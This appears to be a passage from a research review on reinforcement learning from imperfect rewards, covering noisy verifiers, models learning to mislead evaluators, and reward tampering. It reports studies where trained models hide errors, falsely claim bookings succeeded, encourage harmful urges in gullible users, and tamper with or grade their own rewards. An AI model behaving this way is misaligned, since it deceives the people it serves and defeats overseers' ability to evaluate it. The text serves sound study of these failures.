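The researchers also tried training without labels. Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer improved only the maths-specialised Qwen models, and rewarding the model's certainty made performance collapse in every setting. Having few true labels harmed these models much less than having many substitute labels or rewards.

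### What fixed error rates do to a score

The rule given earlier for a verifier with fixed error rates follows from counting its marks. Write FP for the false-positive rate and FN for the false-negative rate, and let a policy succeed on a share *s* of its attempts. The verifier accepts a share 1 − FN of the successes and a share FP of the failures, so the policy's expected score is

s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)s

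The first term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

score of A − score of B = J × (s_A − s_B), where J = 1 − FP − FN

The factor J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the marks carry no information, and when it is negative, the worse policy scores higher. A verifier can have high accuracy and still have a J of 0. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time on a task where 90% of attempts fail, but its J is 0.

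Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to training. They study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method described earlier that compares each response with its group's average. If *p* is the share of bad responses, it changes over time according to

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. When J is positive, bad responses die out. When J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when J is negative, bad responses take over. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificial noise, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the equation predicts.

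On this account, noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not its final result. With FP at 0.1, FN at 0.3 and half the responses bad, J is 0.6 and learning runs at about 61% of its noise-free speed. The slowdown grows late in training. With a perfect verifier, the share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where *t* is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. Cutting that share tenfold takes ten times the total training time with false negatives, instead of about three times. In an experiment of ordinary length, a delay predicted by the theory can therefore look like a permanent loss.

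### Correcting the reward

If developers know the error rates, they can undo the distortion on average. Solving the same rule for the true reward gives the correction that Cai and colleagues propose:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With FP at 0.1 and FN at 0.3, an accepted response receives (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one receives (0 − 0.1)/0.6, or about −0.17. Neither is a possible true reward, but the averages come out right:

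| Response | Accepted (reward 1.5) | Rejected (reward −0.17) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| Wrong | 10% | 90% | 0 |

The correction increases variance. The two corrected values are 1/J apart, which is 1.67 here but would be 10 if J were 0.1. At J = 0, the formula divides by zero because no information is left to recover.

GRPO can also cancel the correction, because it rescales the marks within each group of responses. If a verifier accepts one response in a group of four, the accepted response gets a rescaled value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the marks were the uncorrected 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.5 and −0.17. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values directly to the update, without GRPO's rescaling.

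They also propose a second method that needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1 (0.3 and −0.7 in this example). Correct responses then get an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.6, so the expected update points in the right direction. They estimate FN during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected responses. In their experiments, both methods beat uncorrected training, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

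Both methods assume that the error rates do not depend on the policy. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and the verifier has the error rates above for both, except that it accepts 30% of B's failures because they look more polished. A then scores 46% and B 50%. Correcting both scores with A's rates gives 60% for A and 67% for B, which still wrongly ranks B above A, and by a wider margin.

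### The dispute over noisy rewards

In 2026, three groups reached different conclusions about how much noise training with a verifier can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found little loss at noise rates up to 20%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found losses at every rate tested. Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance varies with the model and the subject.

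| | Plesner and colleagues | *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models |
| Task | Short Python programs | Maths | Maths, science, graph puzzles |
| Fault | Random inversion of test results | Wrong answer keys taken from a model's mistakes | The model's most frequent wrong answer used as the key |
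| Same error at the next visit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Within 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise, about 2 points lower at 30%, much lower from 40% | 1.5 points lower at 10% noise, 9.8 points lower at 100% | Qwen keeps its gains in maths and science up to 70% noise; Llama, and Qwen on graphs, decline from 50% |

The main difference is whether an error repeats. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, a program chose at random, each time a problem came up, whether to invert the test results for all the responses to it. Inverting every result in a group exactly reverses the update. With a 20% chance of inversion, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its clean size, and this fraction is again J. Later visits to the same problem tend to correct the reversed updates.

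A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer each time the problem appears in training, so J for that problem is zero or below, however good the verifier's average over the whole dataset. Anything the model learns about the problem has to come from other problems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found that this happens early in training, when accuracy rose about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems. Accuracy on the mislabelled problems later fell behind.

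Yang and colleagues also distinguish wrong keys that the model sometimes matches from those it never does. If no response matches the key, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the wrong label acts like a missing one. If some responses match it, training reinforces them. Even unmatched keys lowered performance in their tests. As the share of these keys rose from 10% to 50%, the average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 44.5 to 36.1, compared with 24.8 before training. This fall is surprising given Rahman and colleagues' success with eight problems. One possible reason is that problems with unmatched keys use up attempts that could have gone to useful ones.

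Two faults with the same J can also affect training differently. Plesner and colleagues compared ways of distributing 10% noise. Qwen3 8B's best score was about 0.89 when errors applied to a whole group of responses at once, but 0.85 to 0.86 when they applied to individual responses or tests and so changed the ranking within a group. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

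The same study replaced the tests with language model judges, whose errors are not random. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, while training with real tests reached 0.900. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704, and the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's true performance declined. The title's claim therefore doesn't hold for every imperfect verifier. The main result is also somewhat uncertain because it rests on 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

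Pretraining explains much of the variation that Rahman and colleagues found. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether the labels were right or wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. Many of its correct answers also came after reasoning that did not support them. To test whether pretraining was responsible, the researchers gave a Llama base model 52 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of extra mathematical text and then trained it on worked solutions. This model could learn with 70% of its labels wrong. The standard instruction-tuned version did not improve meaningfully, and neither did a version trained on worked solutions without the extra text.

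Another cause of the disagreement is that some of the "wrong" labels were right. An earlier study reported that training on entirely incorrect answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* rechecked that study's data with stronger models and by hand, and removed 16.4% of the labels, mostly correct answers that were in an unexpected form or missing from the key. Training on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points below clean training. Rahman and colleagues also took wrong labels from a model's own output, so an incomplete key could have let some correct answers into their noisy data too.

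The same recheck casts doubt on reward corrections. Cai and colleagues' second method did not reliably help with wrong answer keys, even when the researchers supplied the true noise rate. A wrong key breaks the assumption that errors are independent of the question, so the result limits where the method is useful but doesn't refute the algebra.

The most realistic test used accidental human mistakes. Researchers found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training five models on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training them on the originals. This result deserves more weight when preparing real data than evidence that training tolerates random flips, since human errors stay in the dataset and tend to follow patterns.

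### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), whose labels were rechecked, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no systematic change.

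Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that the equation leaves out. Clipping stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping limits only decreases in its probability. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the net effect of clipping is to favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as computer code without running it, and these solutions tend to have better answers. Training with random and other spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

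Other explanations give the models less credit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to benchmark problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if a model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this would also include questions the model had learned to solve. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point to weak baselines, since a model that scores poorly because of its prompt can appear to learn when it only picks up the expected format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. These explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that the improvement came from something the model already had.

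Robustness results should therefore be compared with the gain from random rewards. If random rewards produce 21.4 of a possible 29.1 points, only 7.7 points depend on the reward being informative. A fault that lowers the gain by two points removes 7% of the total but 26% of the informative part. The nine-point loss from entirely wrong labels is about as large as the whole informative part, and the researchers found that those labels did no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. A model can thus keep most of its improvement even when the labels give it no useful information about correctness.

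*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. Rahman and colleagues tested several families, but their most tolerant models came from the Qwen family, so part of that tolerance may have nothing to do with the labels. Plesner and colleagues' noise sweep comes close to including a meaningless reward. At 50% inversion, the test results carry no information on average, and performance fell well below that of clean training. Their models' resilience at 20% inversion is therefore unlikely to be only an effect of meaningless rewards, although the models could still learn from an unchanged penalty for badly formatted answers.

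## Deception: how a model can learn to mislead its evaluators

Training on human judgments can teach a model to mislead its evaluators, even if nobody intended it. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition.

### Effects and intentions

A functional definition of deception considers only the behaviour's effects. Lang and colleagues use one from Park and colleagues, who define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An intentional definition also considers the agent's aims. Ward and colleagues, for example, require that the agent intend to cause the false belief. They state their definition in structural causal games, which are formal models of causes and choices.

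The two definitions classify differently a simulated robot hand that OpenAI trained from human comparisons in 2017. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned a movement that only looked like grasping. This is deception under the functional definition because the evaluators falsely believed the hand had grasped the ball, training led the hand to make the misleading movement regularly, and the movement earned their approval without a grasp.

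Under the intentional definition, this probably isn't deception. Trial and error can reinforce a movement that happens to look right on camera, even if the controller has no representation of the evaluators or their beliefs. One way to test for intention would be to move the camera. If the hand quickly switched to a movement that looked right from the new angle, intention would be more plausible than if it repeated the old movement.

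In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan asked Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, about their choice of a functional definition. Emmons said they deliberately ignored the agent's internal processes and wanted a trial-and-error notion of deception. Filan raised the case of a person with odd beliefs, which Emmons illustrated with an owner who sees a robot open a refrigerator and concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons answered that the definition matches ordinary usage best when applied to the product of training. If opening the refrigerator earns approval, training will produce a robot that opens refrigerators.

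A functional definition of deception also needs a baseline. Emmons gave the example of a robot that does nothing, which leaves its owner ignorant of a name in the phone book. A robot that read the phone book aloud would leave its owner better informed, but few people would call the idle robot deceptive. Lang and colleagues therefore count only false beliefs about reward, and compare each policy with the one that is truly best at the task.

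### From partial observations to a false reward

Their argument rests on five premises.

1. The policy has access to the full state of the world. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log.
2. From the observation *o*, the evaluator forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), which assigns a probability to each course of events *s* that might have happened. The belief doesn't have to be rational.
3. Each course of events has a true value G(*s*), the sum of its rewards. The evaluator values an observation at the average of G under that belief.
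4. When comparing two observations, the evaluator prefers the first with probability σ(β × the difference in their values). This is the logistic rule used in ordinary RLHF, and a larger β means more reliable choices.
5. The training algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything.

Suppose each course of events always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm then learns the *apparent value* of each course of events, up to a constant:

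G_obs(*s*) = the sum over all *s′* of B(*s′* | *o*) × G(*s′*), where *o* is the observation that *s* produces

Training then selects the policy with the highest average apparent value, V_obs, rather than the one with the highest average true value, V. The fourth premise is favorable to RLHF, as Emmons agreed in the interview, because it lets the algorithm infer exactly how strong each preference is from the evaluator's occasional mistakes. The problem arises even under this premise, and Lang and colleagues show that it also affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

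The *overestimation error* E⁺ of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero. A policy's errors are the averages over everything it might do. With these quantities, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the truly best policy π*:

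| Failure | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*): evaluators overestimate the policy more | V_obs(π) > V_obs(π*): the policy looks better |
| Overjustification | E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*): evaluators underestimate the policy less | V(π) < V(π*): the policy is truly worse |

Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with an example from his childhood. When told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he could carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working, although this took longer and interrupted their television watching. This is overjustification, which makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate but makes performance on the task worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving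 that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

Their theorem is that training under these premises must produce at least one of the two failures whenever it goes wrong. It has three conditions. Observations are deterministic, the policy that training selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy used for comparison does not also have the highest apparent value. The proof is short:

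1. For any course of events, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, since one of the two errors is always zero.
2. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = V_obs(π) − V(π).
3. The selected policy has a higher V_obs than π* and a lower V, so the right-hand side is larger for the selected policy.
4. The left-hand side must be larger too. Either E⁺ is higher than under π*, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

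The theorem holds for any beliefs the evaluator may have, but it follows largely from the definitions. If a policy looks better than another but is worse, the evaluator must be overestimating the first or underestimating the second. The theorem doesn't estimate how much value is lost, and it describes the result of perfect training on unlimited data. Overestimation can also be harmless. In one of the paper's small examples, evaluators overestimate the best action because they can't distinguish its result from an even better one, and training still selects that action.

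Filan also questioned using the optimal policy as the baseline. An optimal policy might keep people better informed than any trained model could, and a normal policy would then count as deceptive by comparison. Conversely, a policy that misleads people would not count as deceptive if the optimal policy misled them more. Emmons replied that the researchers had considered letting users of the definition choose their own baseline, but thought users could too easily choose a bad one. He also believed, without having checked a proof, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary baseline.

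### How much suspicion stops an assistant from hiding errors

The paper's appendix gives numerical rewards for the example of the software assistant that can send its error messages where the user won't read them. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver and is worth a further 10. The penalty for a failed attempt is 5, or 5 + *r* if the assistant hides the failure, where *r* measures how much the user minds the hiding.

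A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user assigns a probability *h* to a hidden failure and 1 − *h* to the assistant having stopped. This probability is the user's suspicion. A visible failure lowers the apparent value by 5, while silence lowers it by *h*(5 + *r*). Hiding errors therefore stops paying when suspicion exceeds

*h* = 5/(5 + *r*)

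If *r* is 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a user who thinks a silent log conceals a failure 80% of the time will still train the assistant to hide errors. A user who objects more strongly to hiding needs less suspicion to prevent this. The threshold is 50% when *r* is 5 and 20% when *r* is 20. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated user's choices and found that the learned behaviour switched where the formula predicts. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether people form beliefs this way.

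The table gives the values for *r* = 1, with the highest value in each group of three in bold.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors logged | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
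| 10% | Stops after the driver | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Tries, with errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing, a suspicious user gets the right behaviour. When the chance is only 10%, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but it doesn't learn to at any level of suspicion. At 50% suspicion it learns deceptive inflation, attempting the CUDA installation and hiding the likely failure. At 90% it learns overjustification instead. It openly makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the user would mistake stopping for a concealed failure.

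Trusting the assistant can also cause problems. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and should then quietly install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful quiet installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as no installation. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and a long log carries a penalty of 1. If the user believes that silence means success with a probability above 30%, the assistant learns to skip the installation and let the user assume that it happened. Below 30%, it learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. It never learns to install the package quietly, because an attempt risks a visible error and skipping doesn't.

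An evaluator can't simply settle on the right level of suspicion, because the model's behaviour depends on that level. Filan pointed out in the interview that if he believes a robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, it will go out of its way to prove its honesty, but if he puts the chance at 1%, it will deceive him. Either belief leads the robot to behave in a way that makes the belief wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when an ideal reasoner knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, but they call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator who knew the policy would have little need to observe the model.

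Emmons described overjustification as a trade-off between getting the task done and staying informed, not as a new danger. He accepted Filan's suggestion that it could be a tax on caution. Someone who wants to know what a model does when unobserved may gladly accept that trade-off, so the two failures are not equally worrying for oversight, even though the theorem treats them alike.

### What remains unknown when beliefs are modelled correctly

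A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could try to repair the fifth premise, which looks like the easiest to fix, by giving the algorithm the correct formula and having it work backward from the choices to the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the values only up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity consists of every change to the rewards that leaves the average value of each observation the same under the evaluator's beliefs. Two reward functions that differ by such a change produce identical choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

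In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the user thinks both cases are equally likely. A successful installation is worth 10 in either case, so the average is 10. But the average would also be 10 if success were worth 110 when the assistant had arranged to hide errors and −90 when it had not. Both sets of values fit all the user's choices, but an assistant trained on the second would always hide its errors.

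In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. The total reward for a course of events is the sum of the rewards for its individual states, and the user sees enough of the other combinations to work out the uncertain one. Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four versions of the two examples. It chose the right action in three, while ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one in all four. In one of those three the ambiguity was still present, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

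The repair also assumes someone can write down what the evaluator believes about every possible course of events. Small errors in that description cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. But people judging a complex task don't hold beliefs about every detail of what happened, and their beliefs differ.

Evaluators can't always solve the problem by voting strategically either. Suppose outcomes *b* and *c* look identical and *c* is better, but attempts at *c* occasionally end in a third outcome, *a*, which is the worst and looks different. If evaluators favour the appearance shared by *b* and *c*, training selects *b*, because it produces that appearance every time. If they favour the appearance of *a*, training selects *a*, so no pattern of votes leads to *c*. Evaluators need better observations, for example from occasional checks that reveal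 everything but take too many resources to run often.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce outputs that mislead real people. Besides the question-answering experiment described earlier, they ran a second version of it with a more general reward model and a third experiment on programming. They used two small models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

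The researchers trained the general reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

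| Experiment | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing, since each question had only two possible answers.

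Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in evaluators' errors. People judging answers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people didn't cause the increase either. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. The researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the task and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

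The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. Many incorrect programs then passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's own tests, while the one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but all of the evaluator's tests. This result is less surprising than the question-answering result, because the reward directly favoured programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. The setup resembles training with a weak verifier more than strict RLHF.

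Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it. One of their results bears on the separate question of whether the model did. A "sleeper agent" is a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. Earlier researchers had detected this code almost perfectly with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own models, it did little better than guessing.

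One explanation is that the probe targeted the wrong pattern. Another is that the models had no internal marker of falsehood, because training rewarded persuasive answers that the models never represented as false. The behaviour would then be deceptive on the functional definition but not on the intentional one, and methods that check a model's internals for signs of lying could miss it.

The study covers two tasks, in which evaluators gave yes-or-no verdicts under a time limit. Wen and colleagues leave open whether evaluators would be harder to mislead if they were more skilled or gave more detailed feedback.

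### Targeting the users who can be misled

The models in that experiment had no information about the person judging them, so they had to find arguments that worked on evaluators in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can often infer from the conversation who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does with that information.

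The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to produce more conversations like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four of their settings. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead and enjoyed it gave better ratings.

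The booking setting closely resembles the software assistant. The model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as though it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

In the fourth setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or violence. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement, so they made only some of them "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else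 appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when traits other than gullibility distinguished the gameable users.

To see why a small minority is enough, suppose ordinary users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while gameable users give them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
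| Encouragement for gameable users only | 0.802 |

If the model couldn't tell its users apart, the majority's ratings would protect the minority, because encouraging everyone scores very badly. Once it can tell them apart, those ratings no longer affect how it treats the minority. Encouraging only the minority raises the average score by just 0.012, but it doesn't lower the score for anyone else, so training still favors it. A signal can therefore be accurate for 98% of users and still teach the model to harm the other 2%.

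Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. With the same share of gameable users, the trained model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity matched those of the original model, so these tests also missed the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues didn't use real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such models would raise ethical problems. They also describe their setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. They found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. Wen and colleagues provide evidence that real people can be misled, but their models didn't target anyone. Neither experiment shows a deployed chatbot singling out vulnerable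 people, but together they make it plausible that one trained directly on user ratings would.

The trained models' chains of thought usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included open plans to manipulate the user. The researchers do not infer intention from this reasoning, because it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Two remedies helped less than expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead,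 which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to detect. Training still rewarded harmful behaviour that users approved of and the filter missed.

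## Deliberate corruption: tampering by the model and poisoning by people

Models can interfere with the process that grades them, and people who supply training data can falsify it. Such interference differs from arguing well for a wrong answer, which misleads the evaluator but doesn't change the grading process.

### Three places to interfere

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering by what the agent changes. The agent may change the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a number, or the information that reaches this program. Developers often train the reward function on human feedback, so an agent can also change the function indirectly by interfering with that feedback.

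| What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | A game-playing agent uses a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* to run its own code and set its score |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward |
| The inputs to the reward function | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving |

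The *Super Mario* bug is real, but the agent that exploits it is hypothetical, as are the other two examples. Researchers also call this behaviour "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains and forgot to eat.

Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. They might assume that the agent won't edit its own source code or avoid the people who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by breaking such an assumption. A standard Markov decision process doesn't include these assumptions or mark any part of the world as the reward function, so nobody can identify tampering from the process alone.

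### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step, the agent receives

observed reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings *d* and *r* can each be +1 or −1. The designers want *d* = +1 and *r* = −1, but the program starts with these values swapped. One tile contains a user who corrects both settings when the agent passes. Each setting also has its own tile and changes sign when the agent steps on it. The designers assume that the agent will neither walk around the user nor step on the settings.

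An agent that passes the user and delivers one diamond earns 1 per step. If it makes both settings +1 and delivers a rock as well, it observes a reward of 2 per step, although the intended reward is now 0.

Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two paths lead from the agent's action to its reward:

- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward
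- action → settings of the reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use only the first path. An event is an *instrumental goal* for an agent if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's observed reward. Because of the second path, changing the settings may be such a goal, but it isn't necessarily one, since the reward function might already give every state the maximum reward. If no path runs through the settings, the agent has no incentive to change them, so the proposed remedies remove the second path by changing what the agent optimises.

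| How the agent evaluates its plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Makes both settings +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By today's reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| By today's reward function, ignoring the effect of later changes | Passes the user, leaves the settings alone and collects diamonds |
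| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would reward diamonds, and collects them |

An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. However, it may predict that a new function would make it act in ways that score poorly under the current one. It then protects the current function from all changes, including corrections, and in the example it keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how a new function would change its behavior accepts corrections but doesn't protect its reward function from accidental changes. Designers have to decide whether accepting corrections or preventing accidents matters more.

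An agent that estimates what the user wants can prepare for a correction. It also has an incentive to gather more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Its designers must specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

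In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area. The fakes block the agent's own view, which gives it some reason to keep the camera clear. That reason disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate cameras. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, because it needs accurate beliefs to plan. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

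### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without interfering with anything. The boat that circled in a lagoon collected points under rules that worked as written. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and don't count it as tampering. They do treat tampering with inputs as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function still runs as written but receives misleading inputs. Their remedies don't help designers who have specified the wrong reward.

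The distinction matters in practice because designers can fix gaming by writing a better reward, but to prevent tampering they have to keep the agent from controlling the measurement (Africa and Ting, 2026, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*).

Some cases are hard to classify as either exploiting a flawed reward or tampering with inputs. Africa and Ting mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example of exploiting a flawed reward. But the hand also changed how the camera image related to what it was supposed to show. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, such a change is input tampering only if it goes beyond what the designers intended to allow, and the hand's designers probably never considered that question.

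### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own outputs. If the judgment also sets the reward, the model can raise its reward by giving itself a higher grade.

Africa and Ting first prove that an ideal agent would do this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most *q* < 1 on average, and a tampering action that earns 1 is always available. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

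1. Tampering at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more.
2. One step of honest work earns at most *q*, and everything after it is worth at most γ/(1 − γ).
3. The difference is at least 1 − *q*, so an honest step always costs the agent something.

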